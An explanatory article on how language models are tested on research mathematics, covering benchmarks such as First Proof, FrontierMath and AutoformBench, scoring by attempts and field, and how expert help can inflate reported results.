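# Measuring What Language Models Can Do in Specialist Mathematics, With and Without Expert Help

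## What does it mean to test a language model on research mathematics?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text of its own, so it can answer questions in ordinary language. Testing one on research mathematics means giving it problems like those professional mathematicians work on, under conditions others can inspect, and counting how many it solves. Such tests are recent. Early in 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) observed in *First Proof* that most mathematical tests of AI systems still used contest questions, which have little to do with how researchers work.

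### The part of research that tests cover

Mathematicians begin with unanswered questions, and they often have to write new definitions to make those questions precise. When they think they know an answer but cannot yet justify it, they state it as a conjecture. A conjecture becomes a theorem when someone finds a proof, an argument that derives the statement step by step from accepted facts. Long proofs rest on lemmas, smaller statements that the author proves along the way.

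Much of the difficulty in research mathematics can come before the proof begins. Abouzaid and colleagues give the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old question about three-dimensional shapes that Grigori Perelman settled in the early 2000s. Before he could settle it, William Thurston had to develop a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a new kind of dynamics to describe how they change.

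Tests leave out that earlier work. First Proof, a project that mathematicians run to test AI systems on unpublished problems, covers only the last stage of research, after somebody has chosen the question and built the framework. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) rate the discovery of good conjectures and definitions at least as highly as proving, but admit that they have no concrete proposal for measuring it. One of their ten problems, from Sucharit Sarkar of UCLA, shows how much such a test can miss. It asks about the shape of a new geometric object built from the ways of joining the letters of a word with arcs. The AI systems received the definition of this object, but Sarkar says the novelty lies in that definition and that anyone who understands it can deduce the object's properties fairly easily.

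First Proof's problems are also restricted to those with fairly short proofs. The human proofs ran to about five pages in the first batch and at most eight in the second, and the limit rose to twelve in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). Most of the problems in the first batch were lemmas from larger works, whose main results Abouzaid and colleagues thought were beyond the systems of the time. A high score on such problems is good evidence that a model can prove a well-posed statement of modest size, but it does not show whether the model could have found the statement or seen why it mattered.

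### Three kinds of test

The easiest tests to mark consist of questions with a checkable final answer, such as a number or a formula. In April and May 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 such questions, most of them at a workshop in Leipzig. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Balakin, Bóna and colleagues, 2026) presents the collection. One question is about permutations, which are arrangements of the numbers from 1 to n in a row. An inversion is a pair of numbers in which the larger comes first. A permutation avoids the pattern 1324 if no four of its entries, read from left to right, are in the same relative order as 1, 3, 2, 4. How many permutations of 20 numbers avoid both 1324 and 2314 and have exactly 30 inversions? There are about 2.4 × 10^18 permutations of 20 numbers, far too many to list, so a solver has to understand something of their structure. The answer is still a single whole number, which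 a marker can compare with the key.

Checking only the final answer can miss a faulty argument that ends in the right number, which is why the Leipzig contributors had to write questions whose answers a reader could not guess. The answer key may also be wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, runs a well-known collection of problems called FrontierMath, in which the model submits a short computer program that returns its answer. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the organisation revised 135 of the 350 problems in June 2026 and removed another 12, so 42% of the original set contained errors.

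Most research mathematics has no final answer to compare, so the test has to be a proof that specialists grade. One problem in First Proof's second batch can be stated in terms of coins. Each coin lands heads with the same probability p and has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The coins that land heads therefore weigh p on average. The problem is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, they weigh at least p with probability at least p. Simple examples rule out many values. With three coins of weight 1/3 and any p between 1/3 and 1/2, at least two coins must land heads, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, less than p. With two coins of weight 1/2 and any p between 1/2 and 1, both must land heads, which has probability p², also less than p. The difficulty is with small p, where Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, proved the inequality for p up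 to 10^-46 by connecting it with an old conjecture about sets of numbers. They suspect that reaching 1/3 may be about as hard as proving the full conjecture.

Solutions to such problems cannot be checked against an answer key. Abouzaid and colleagues instead sent each one to two or three referees, as journals do. These specialists judged whether the proof was correct without knowing which system had written it. They could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. In doubtful cases, a gap counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent colleague to repair it and would not need to check the repair. The rule is sensible, but honest referees could still disagree. Refereeing is also laborious, because 39 solutions took 30 referees and the work must be repeated for every new system.

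Tests can also use open problems, which nobody has solved. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, collected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, nearly all from questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. One of these questions is how many colours it takes to paint the whole plane so that no two points at distance exactly 1 share a colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7. *FrontierMath Erdős* splits the question into three conjectures, one for each value, and a model earns credit if it proves or disproves any of them.

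An open problem has no answer key, so the model must submit a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this check establishes only that the proof is valid for the formal statement. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement captures the intended problem and that the result is new. Formal proofs can also be enormous. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the distance 1 can occur among points in the plane. The ordinary proof took 18 pages and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the ordinary proof could cite. A failure on this test is therefore hard to interpret, because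 the model may have lacked the right idea, or may have had it and run out of budget while writing it in Lean.

### What a score belongs to

The language model that does the reasoning is often only one part of the system being tested. A harness is software that calls a model, known as its base model, many times, splits up the work and checks results before giving an answer. A harness and its base model can perform very differently. First Proof (2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems when called directly, while a harness that uses it among other base models solved nine.

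A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a system solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability q of solving a given problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its probability of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. For q = 0.1 and k = 20, this is about 88%, so a problem that the model fails to solve nine times in ten will usually count as solved.

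Balakin and colleagues had each of three models attempt all 100 Leipzig questions 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 20% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 15%, so Gemini was ahead on pass@1. But Claude solved 44 questions at least once and Gemini only 40, so Claude was ahead on pass@20. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, solved 27 questions every time, 25 never, and 48 only some of the time, so for almost half the collection, whether it can solve a question has no yes-or-no answer. Pass@20 also assumes that whoever marks the attempts has the answer key. A mathematician with an open problem and 20 conflicting attempts has to work out which of them, if any, is right.

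Elicitation means getting a model to show its ability through prompts, tools, computing power and repeated attempts, without giving it mathematical ideas. When Balakin and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the Leipzig questions with web search but no code execution, it solved 68. With code execution and a higher effort setting, it solved 90.

Elicitation does not include mathematical help. A run is autonomous if no person gives mathematical input after the problem is stated, and supervised if a person gives mathematical input at some point before the result is reported. This input most often comes from expert supervision, which is mathematical help from a specialist during the work and includes choosing the problem, giving hints, correcting errors, and picking or repairing attempts. A run is still autonomous if the harness selects the best of ten proofs by itself, but it is supervised if a mathematician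 reads the ten and submits the best, because the mathematician has used judgement that the model may not have. OpenAI acknowledged that some of its entries for First Proof's first batch were the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgement, so those runs were supervised under this definition even if the model wrote all the mathematics.

A score can also reflect memory. Contamination is the presence of a test problem or its solution in a model's training data. To avoid it, First Proof uses unpublished problems, whose authors promise not to discuss them with any AI system beforehand except through a service that retains no data. In *LemmaBench*, Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat (2026) instead keep updating their test with lemmas from newly posted papers. No precaution works indefinitely. The Leipzig questions have been public since June 2026, though without their answers, and Balakin and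 colleagues expect later models to do better on them for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability. What counts as contamination is also not always clear, since a model may adapt a published proof to a neighbouring problem, as human mathematicians do.

### Where models stand, and the two comparisons

By December 2026 it was clear that language models can sometimes solve very hard problems in research mathematics. Tests are still needed to measure how reliably they do so, in which fields, and with whose help. OpenAI reported a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, where Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% early in the year, according to the technology news site The Decoder. On the Leipzig questions, the best result from a single attempt rose from 44 in May to 91 in September. In October OpenAI released manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 of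 the roughly 4,000 open problems its model had tried, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). By 29 October, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), according to its running list. But when Epoch AI tested models in September with one attempt and a $300 budget per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra solved two and four other models solved none.

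Breadth is the range of mathematical fields in which a model solves problems of a given difficulty, and depth is the hardest level of problem that it solves reliably within one field. Most existing tests address breadth, but they cover fields unevenly. Of the 100 Leipzig questions, 36 involve algebraic geometry and 22 algebraic combinatorics, but only three involve number theory and one probability theory (a question can belong to several areas). A model could get the probability question wrong and still score 99, or get it right while knowing little else about probability. The ten problems in First Proof's second batch come from ten different specialties, so coverage is good but each specialty has only one problem. The Erdős collection leans towards number theory and combinatorics, and seven of its conjectures concern Sidon sets, sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same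 sum.

Measuring the effect of expert help requires comparing the model working alone with the model working alongside an expert. The comparison only works if the problems, base model, harness and number of attempts stay the same. Announced breakthroughs rarely allow this comparison because, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, the prompts and conversations behind them have mostly stayed private.

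People often mix the two comparisons. A topologist who gets a proof out of a model after an afternoon of corrections has seen one supervised run in one field. The score of 91 out of 100 on the Leipzig questions comes from autonomous runs across 25 overlapping areas, and only three of the questions are in topology. Neither result confirms or refutes the other. To measure how much the topologist contributed, researchers would have to give the same model the same problem several more times without help. Testing whether topology is one of the model's weaker fields would require many topology problems, matched for difficulty with problems from other fields.

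## Why can a model be strong across mathematics and weak in one specialty?

Suppose a test has 300 problems, 270 from well-studied fields and 30 from one niche. A model that solves 90% of the first group and 20% of the second solves 243 + 6 = 249 problems, or 83%. Another model that solved 83% of the problems in every field would get the same score, but it would be far more useful to a mathematician who works in the niche.

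An overall score weights each field by its number of problems. The niche has a tenth of the problems here, so improving from 20% to 90% on them would raise the model's overall score by only seven percentage points. Real tests can be much more lopsided. *SOOHAK* (2026), by Son, Kim and colleagues, presents 1,141 problems for a South Korean government competition between AI developers, with 269 in number theory and one in mathematical logic. Getting the logic problem wrong would lower a model's score by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

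Separate scores for each field would help if each field had enough problems. If a model can solve 20% of the problems in a niche and the test has 30 of them, it will get between two and ten right about 96% of the time, which is enough to show that it is weak there. If the test has only three, the model has a 49% chance of getting at least one right and scoring at least 33%. That score would not distinguish it from a much better model.

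### Why broad tests favour models over people

A model can beat any single mathematician on a mixed test through breadth alone, because no mathematician knows every field. Suppose five mathematicians from five different fields each solve 80% of the problems in their own field and none elsewhere. On a test that draws equally on the five fields, each of them scores 16%. A model that solves 30% of the problems in every field beats all five, even though each of them does far better than the model in their own field.

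*How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 competition at MIT in which Epoch AI, the organiser, tried to allow for this. About forty people, some with research training in a field and some undergraduates with strong competition records, formed eight teams and had 4.5 hours to answer 23 FrontierMath questions. They could search the internet and write code, but not use AI tools. Seven questions were general, and the other 16 came from topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. The organisers chose questions to suit the participants because they wanted to compare reasoning more than knowledge. Even so, no team had experts in all four specialist areas.

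The teams solved 19% of the questions on average, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. Together, the eight teams solved 35%, including every question o4-mini solved. Neither human figure is a fair baseline. The average includes questions outside a team's members' fields, and the combined figure compares up to eight human attempts at each question with one by the model. Epoch AI estimated the comparable human figure at 20–30%. It also tried to adjust for the easier mix of questions in the full FrontierMath collection, which raised the two human figures to about 30% and 52%. But the same adjustment would have given o4-mini 37%, and its actual score on the full collection was 19%, so there is little reason to trust the adjustment.

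SOOHAK's human baseline has the same problem. Twenty-five people in five teams worked on 79 questions for 4.5 hours, again with any tools except AI. Combined, the teams solved 40 questions (50.6%), counting any question that at least one team solved. Gemini 3 Pro solved 60.8% with one attempt at each question and was the only model to beat the teams' combined score. The best team, mathematics undergraduates with olympiad experience, solved 30 questions, more than a team of researchers with PhDs.

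Son and colleagues attribute this to the format rather than to ability. A short time limit suits people trained for contests, who look for quick routes, and a broad test has few questions in any one researcher's specialty. People also tended to avoid long questions full of notation, even when these were not especially hard, while the models put similar effort into all of them. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, neither competition measured what a specialist can do. To measure that, the organisers would have had to give topologists, for example, only topology problems and probably several days to solve them.

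### Scores by subject

Son and colleagues also broke their results down by field. They used a language model to sort the problems by the Mathematics Subject Classification, the standard index of mathematical fields, and compared 18 models on each class with at least 20 problems. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, so their scores are out of date, but the differences between fields are still informative.

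| Class | Problems | Mean of 18 models | Best score | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series and summability | 36 | 69.8% | 80.6% | Grok 4.1 Fast |
| Real functions | 115 | 59.4% | 75.1% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Number theory | 269 | 57.8% | 71.9% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Geometry | 95 | 48.0% | 65.3% | Grok 4.1 Fast |
| Probability | 24 | 45.7% | 59.7% | Grok 4.1 Fast |
| Linear algebra | 33 | 38.7% | 55.6% | GPT-OSS-120B |
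| Combinatorics | 131 | 31.2% | 51.9% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Convex and discrete geometry | 30 | 24.7% | 57.8% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Rings and algebras | 24 | 14.6% | 48.6% | Gemini 3 Pro |

The mean for series is 55 points above the mean for rings and algebras, but the algebra problems may simply have been harder. The class sizes add up to the whole collection, so each class can mix olympiad-style exercises with research-level problems and even with submissions that reviewers had rejected as ill-posed, where the right response is to point out the flaw. Son and colleagues think that the uniformly high and low scores probably reflect difficulty. Measuring breadth requires comparing problems of the same difficulty across specialties, and this table does not hold difficulty fixed.

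The change of leader from class to class is better evidence that particular models had particular strengths, though there are other possible explanations. Grok 4.1 Fast led in three classes, even though it was right in only 18% of its attempts at the 340 hardest problems, compared with 30% for Gemini 3 Pro. On the 702 easier problems the two were almost level, at 71% for Grok and 72% for Gemini, so a small difference could decide the lead in any class made up mostly of easy ones. The classes are also small. Probability has 24 problems, so each is worth about four percentage points, and the highest of 18 noisy scores is always partly due to luck. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), led in linear algebra only when it ran at a higher reasoning setting and with five times the usual output limit. These settings also raised the share of hard problems that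 it solved at least once in three attempts from 19% to 30%, so its lead may come more from the settings than from any special strength in linear algebra.

### FrontierMath and what happens when a broad test saturates

A test is saturated when the best models all score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them. FrontierMath became saturated in less than two years. Epoch AI released it in November 2024, after more than 60 mathematicians had helped write its problems, and the leading models at the time solved under 2% of them. This history comes from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Tier 1 is roughly at the level of hard undergraduate or olympiad problems, Tier 2 at the level of advanced graduate courses, and Tier 3 at the level of early doctoral research. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the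 hardest problems might remain unsolved by AI for several years.

Epoch AI added Tier 4 to FrontierMath in July 2025. Most of its 50 problems came from professors and postdoctoral researchers, who spent weeks on a short research project in their own area and turned the result into a question with a checkable answer. Epoch AI suggested that AI might not solve some of them for decades. Other hard collections seemed equally difficult for models for a while. Son and colleagues reported that models had failed to solve at least 23 of the 25 problems in Riemann-Bench, which was published in April 2026.

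Two of the Tier 4 problems are public, and Epoch AI tests models on the rest. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13%, in 2025. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15, or 31%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In June Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven because of errors, so later scores are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. On the corrected set GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 90.2% and GPT-6 Astra 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 remaining private problems. 量子位 reported that by 12 September each problem in the tier had been solved at least once by some model, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

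OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see part of it, which is a reason to be wary of its scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI then had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them, along with 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4 and their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If this access had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better on the 28 problems than on the 20, but GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 and ten of the 20. GPT-5.4 Pro likewise solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. On Tiers 1 to 3, it did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, solving 52% of them and 42% of the others, but Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. With groups this small, the comparison could only have revealed a large advantage.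 Later scores are more convincing because Anthropic, which did not have OpenAI's access, reached 90% with Claude Fable 5.

Saturation is good evidence that the best models have no glaring weakness in the fields that Tier 4 covers, at least on questions with a definite final answer. It is much weaker evidence of depth in any one field. The 41 problems are spread over analysis, number theory, combinatorics, topology, algebraic geometry and other areas, so each has only a handful. If a field has three problems, a model that could solve only 37% of similar problems would still solve all three about one time in twenty, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. Many specialties have no problem in the tier.

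A model can also reach a correct final answer with less understanding than the problem's author intended. When GPT-5.2 Pro solved two problems by Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics (counting with the tools of calculus), Pantone judged the solutions valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts. GPT-5.4 Pro solved another Tier 4 problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about, which let it skip much of the intended work. The last problem to be solved was also Pantone's, and this time he found the AI's solution quite close to his own. That solution is better evidence of depth than an unexplained correct answer, because it shows that the model could solve the problem much as the specialist did.

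More attempts can make up for a model's unreliability, but they may not help when a problem is too deep for it. In October 2025, when models had solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once, Epoch AI randomly picked ten problems that GPT-5 had failed in all 32 attempts and ran the model another 100 times on each. GPT-5 solved none of them, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*.

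A saturated test cannot show where that limit now lies. In the same month that GPT-6 Astra saturated Tier 4, it solved only two of the 68 conjectures in the Erdős collection, which also requires formal proofs. Two models that score 98% and 90% on Tier 4 may perform similarly or very differently on harder problems.

### Why a niche might be harder for a model

SOOHAK's organisers paid up to $3,623 for a problem, and for the hardest group they wanted problems that a panel of large open-weight models could not solve, so contributors had a good reason to find out where models fail. In interviews, contributors said that such problems were easiest to write when the relevant mathematics was absent from accessible papers, scattered across obscure sources or behind paywalls. This fits how models learn, since a small literature gives a model fewer examples of arguments that work in a field than a large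 one does.

Some of what specialists know is folklore, meaning facts and rules of thumb that experts could justify with some work but that nobody has published as a theorem. One SOOHAK problem asks for the simplest member of a family of four-dimensional spaces in which a certain three-dimensional space, Σ(3, 5, 49), fits smoothly. The problem's contributor doubts that anyone could get the answer just by combining published results. A published proof shows that Σ(3, 5, 49) is the boundary of a certain four-dimensional shape. A solver would probably have to rework that construction with Kirby calculus, a technique for drawing four-dimensional shapes as diagrams of linked loops, and show that the shape is simpler than the proof establishes. As far as the contributor knows, nobody has published this improvement.

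These reports come from people who chose problems to defeat the models of 2025, so they do not show how much of a model's failure comes from a thin literature and how much from the problem being hard for anyone. They suggest that the weakness shifts as tools improve. One contributor said that in an earlier project in 2025 a single specialised paper could sometimes yield a hard problem, but models had since become better at searching, so a hard problem increasingly had to combine ideas from several papers. Search can make up for scarce literature, but it cannot find folklore that nobody has written down.

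A model may also rely on an assumption that usually holds. In January 2026, the mathematician who wrote one unsolved Tier 4 problem thought that models were failing because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had to try when he met the problem in his own research, and he believed that models might see that the truth was more subtle if they tried too. Specialists often know such exceptions from experience, but a model trained mostly on neighbouring fields may not.

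New definitions could cause trouble for a similar reason. A model's training data contains many arguments about prime numbers, but for an object defined last month the model has only the definition. A new definition doesn't necessarily make a problem hard, as Sarkar said of his First Proof problem about words and arcs. To find out whether unfamiliarity itself is a handicap, researchers would need pairs of equally difficult problems, one about a new object and one about a familiar one.

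Gaps in formal libraries matter only when a test requires a formal proof. Lean's main library, Mathlib, covers some fields well and others hardly at all, and a model has to write any missing definitions and theorems itself before it can start on the problem.

### Results by textbook

If these causes affected some models much more than others, each model would have its own weak fields. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a Meta-led study, found little sign of this. It used 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources, mostly MIT lecture notes. Experts wrote each theorem's statement in Lean. Nine models then tried to write a formal proof, given the source's ordinary proof and a budget of $200 per theorem. GPT-6 Astra solved the most and Claude Opus 4.8 the fewest.

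| Source | Theorems | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-Dimensional Statistics | 25 | 25 | 25 | 21 |
| Stacks Project | 32 | 31 | 28 | 20 |
| Arithmetic Geometry | 26 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Number Theory | 24 | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| Elliptic Curves | 27 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Tensor Categories | 13 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Algebraic Geometry | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| All 24 sources | 341 | 281 | 211 | 150 |

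Astra's results are a real example of the averaging problem. It solved 82% of the theorems overall but only 41% of those about elliptic curves, a type of curve central to modern number theory. Without the elliptic curve theorems its score would be 86%, so the large source on which it did worst lowered its overall score by only about four points.

But elliptic curves were hard for every model, and none of the others solved more than seven of the 27. For 30 of the 36 pairs of models, the stronger one solved at least 95% of what the weaker one solved. Astra failed on only one theorem that another model solved. Chance explains little of this pattern. When Arnal and colleagues ran two of the models three times on 72 of the theorems, each got the same result all three times on 69 of them. Models do have different strengths across broader subjects, though. Epoch AI's *AI in math* notes that Anthropic's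 Claude models have tended to do better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general level would predict. Within mathematics, AutoformBench gives little reason to choose a model by field.

The name of a field is also an unreliable guide to difficulty. Claude Opus 5 solved one of the eight theorems from a course in algebraic geometry, but 28 of the 32 from the Stacks Project, a huge online reference work on algebraic geometry and the algebra behind it. Arnal and colleagues think difficulty depends on how much supporting theory a model has to build. Supporting definitions and lemmas made up 94% of the code that the proofs depended on in Astra's accepted solutions, and theorems with longer Astra solutions tended to be solved by fewer models (a correlation of −0.84). This fits their explanation, but the correlation does not show whether a proof is long because the library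 covers little of the needed theory or because the mathematics is intricate.

Access to the textbook raised Claude Opus 5's score by only four theorems out of 341 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's by three, which Arnal and colleagues attribute to the models' strong mathematical knowledge. That seems right for material that universities teach, but the experiment doesn't test what happens in a field with hardly any literature. The team also chose theorems that Mathlib did not cover directly but whose foundations it covered well enough for a model to make progress. Using a textbook and requiring these foundations both exclude specialties in which a few dozen people share much of what they know by word of mouth. SOOHAK's contributors found it easiest to stump models with mathematics of that kind.

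## How does an expert's help make a model look stronger than it is?

A specialist who works with a model can give it unwritten knowledge it lacks. If the model then produces a correct proof, some of the credit belongs to the specialist, even if the model wrote every line. The specialist can help before the model starts, while it works or after it finishes, and people also choose which results to report.

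### Choosing and wording the problem

If a model can solve 12 of 600 open problems, a random sample of 20 would include, on average, fewer than one it can solve. A specialist who is good at spotting easy problems might pick 20 that include ten of the 12, raising the model's success rate from 2% to 50% without any improvement in the model.

Spotting easy problems takes training. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, problem 339 caught his attention because it seemed too straightforward to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. Such judgement can help a model even when it runs autonomously. Abouzaid and colleagues put significant effort into finding the lemmas in First Proof's first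 batch, and a model that proves one of them has not had to break the larger problem into lemmas.

An expert can also help a model through the wording of a problem. The mathematicians who wrote the ten questions in First Proof's first batch also published comments on the models' mistakes. Question 2, by Paul Nelson, asks whether a single function works for every member of a large family of algebraic objects. In some attempts the model chose a different function for each object, which is a much easier problem with a well-known solution. Similarly, for every whole number there is a larger one, but no single whole number is larger than all the others. An expert who saw the mistake and told the model to choose one function before considering the objects would be giving it mathematical help without changing the question.

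Question 3, by Lauren Williams, asks for a Markov chain (a random process whose next step depends only on its current state) with a given long-run probability distribution. The models' best answer used the standard Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which can produce a chain for any distribution because it uses the distribution itself to define the steps. The question explicitly excluded such trivial answers. A person who explained why this one was trivial would have steered the model towards the real problem.

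Some rewording only elicits what the model can already do. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make problems sound easier than they were, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. This adds no mathematics, and a harness could do it automatically for every problem.

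### Hints, corrections and repairs

A short hint can contain most of a proof. For example, among any 51 different whole numbers from 1 to 100, one must divide another. This is hard to see until somebody suggests writing each number as a power of 2 times an odd number, so that 24 becomes 8 × 3 and 36 becomes 4 × 9. There are only 50 odd numbers below 100, so two of the 51 numbers have the same odd part, and the smaller of the two divides the larger. A model that finishes the proof after this hint has done only the routine part.

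In research, the hint may be just the title of a paper. Question 9 in First Proof's first batch, by Joe Kileel, is a variant of a theorem that he and two colleagues published in 2024. He thinks a model that finds and understands their paper has a head start. Finding the paper is part of the work, so a person who names it has done that part for the model. Telling a model to retry an earlier approach is a subtler hint. It adds no new mathematics, but it tells the model which of many possible approaches somebody thinks is worth more time.

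Experts can also stop a model from wasting effort. Nikhil Srivastava's question 4 is whether an inequality holds for polynomials whose roots are all real. The inequality is false for polynomials in general, so any correct proof must use the fact that the roots are real. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro's attempt never did, and Srivastava could tell that its strategy was bound to fail. If he had told the model why, it could have abandoned the strategy at once and looked for one that uses the real roots.

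A specialist may repair a model's proof after the model has finished. Mohammed Abouzaid's question 8 is about smoothing a surface made of flat faces in four-dimensional space. The best attempts smoothed the surface correctly near each corner but made mistakes when joining the pieces. One assumed that the regions around the edges could be kept separate from the regions around the corners, which is impossible because every edge ends at a corner. Abouzaid thought the errors could be fixed, but only with long calculations. If a specialist did those calculations, the proof would be correct and the model might get credit for a step it had missed. The missing step may well be the hardest one. Abouzaid and colleagues report that referees of First Proof's second batch often found that AI solutions treated routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the difficult ones.

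It is not always obvious when a reader's question becomes mathematical help. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, consider a reviewer who asks for clarification of a technical point, after which the model makes its argument more rigorous. They think this could still count as autonomous if the full transcript shows that the reviewer supplied no mathematical ideas. But they point out that on problems this hard, only an expert knows which step to ask about. A specialist who asks "why?" only at the faulty line has found the error for the model, which a non-specialist asking it at every line would not do.

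### Picking the best attempt

If a model proves a statement correctly in 10% of its attempts, eight independent attempts have a 57% chance of including at least one correct proof (1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 0.57). Only someone who can recognise a correct proof benefits from this higher success rate. A person who chose one of the eight at random would have a 10% chance of choosing a correct proof, the same as if the model had run once.

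Many readers fall between these two cases. Suppose a reader goes through the attempts in order and submits the first one that looks right, accepting every correct proof but also 30% of the wrong ones. The probability that an attempt is wrong and the reader rejects it is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the probability of submitting a correct proof is 0.1 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + … + 0.63^7) ≈ 26%. About 71% of the time, the reader submits a wrong one. With the same eight attempts, a perfect judge would submit a correct proof 57% of the time, and someone who cannot judge them would do so 10% of the time.

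The calculation assumes that the model has a 10% chance of solving this problem. If 10% is instead its average over ten problems, one that it always solves and nine that it never solves, eight attempts at each problem will solve no more of them than one attempt would, no matter who picks the answer.

Feng and colleagues' results show how much picking the better of two answers can raise a score. They ran two versions of Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, on First Proof's first batch of ten problems. By the majority verdict of the experts they consulted, one version solved four problems and the other solved five. Picking the better answer to each problem raised the total to six.

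On question 7, one version's proof was correct and the other's was fatally flawed. The flawed proof relied on the claim that if a symmetry swaps the points of a space in pairs and leaves none fixed, the space's Euler characteristic must be even. (For a simple solid, this number is corners minus edges plus faces.) The claim is true for finite shapes but false for some infinite ones. Aletheia's checking step marked the proof as fixable, but the error survived the revision. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes the error as highly concealed and reports that GPT-5.4 had difficulty constructing a precise argument against it. An unaided reader with no background in topology would probably have done no better.

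Feng and colleagues did not interact with Aletheia while it worked, and they read the First Proof rules as allowing people to choose among attempts. But they thought that choosing offered "a potentially huge performance advantage" unrelated to AI ability, and they admitted that they had used their expertise to choose a preferred answer. The scores of four and five therefore better measure what Aletheia did alone, and the six counts as a supervised result.

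### First Proof's first batch

The organisers released the ten questions on 5 February 2026 and their own solutions on 13 February, and anyone could try the questions in between. The project's rules required a model to produce its proof autonomously, without human input for any mathematical idea or to help it isolate the core of the problem. Participants were asked to share complete transcripts, but nobody enforced the rules, and the organisers did not grade the submissions. Mathematicians judged correctness through informal discussion.

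The organisers had tested the questions themselves on 4 and 5 February, with Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. They gave no hints and asked for no corrections, and one of their two prompts discouraged the model from searching the internet. Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that the models produced confident proofs for every problem but that only those for questions 9 and 10 were correct. The organisers commented on the best answers they obtained, so even this count involved some selection. Other answers to question 9 wrongly claimed that the relations it asked for did not exist.

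Both successes were close to published work. Question 9 was related to work from 2024, and the main idea of the solution to question 10 was in an older preprint. Tamara Kolda, who wrote question 10, explains in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that the two models' solutions were so similar that she suspected they came from a known result. Neither model had cited it, so she had to find the source herself. The solution was still useful to her because it needed less computation than her own.

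OpenAI worked on the questions with a model that it was still training. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) describes several kinds of human involvement. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After feedback from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed material between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation.

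The company first thought six of its ten proofs were probably correct. It then withdrew its claim about question 2 after reading the organisers' comments and further analysis by other mathematicians. That left questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, whose proofs still appeared to be correct in March, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

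| System | Human involvement | Questions judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Public models, tested by the organisers | No hints; question authors judged the best answers | 9, 10 |
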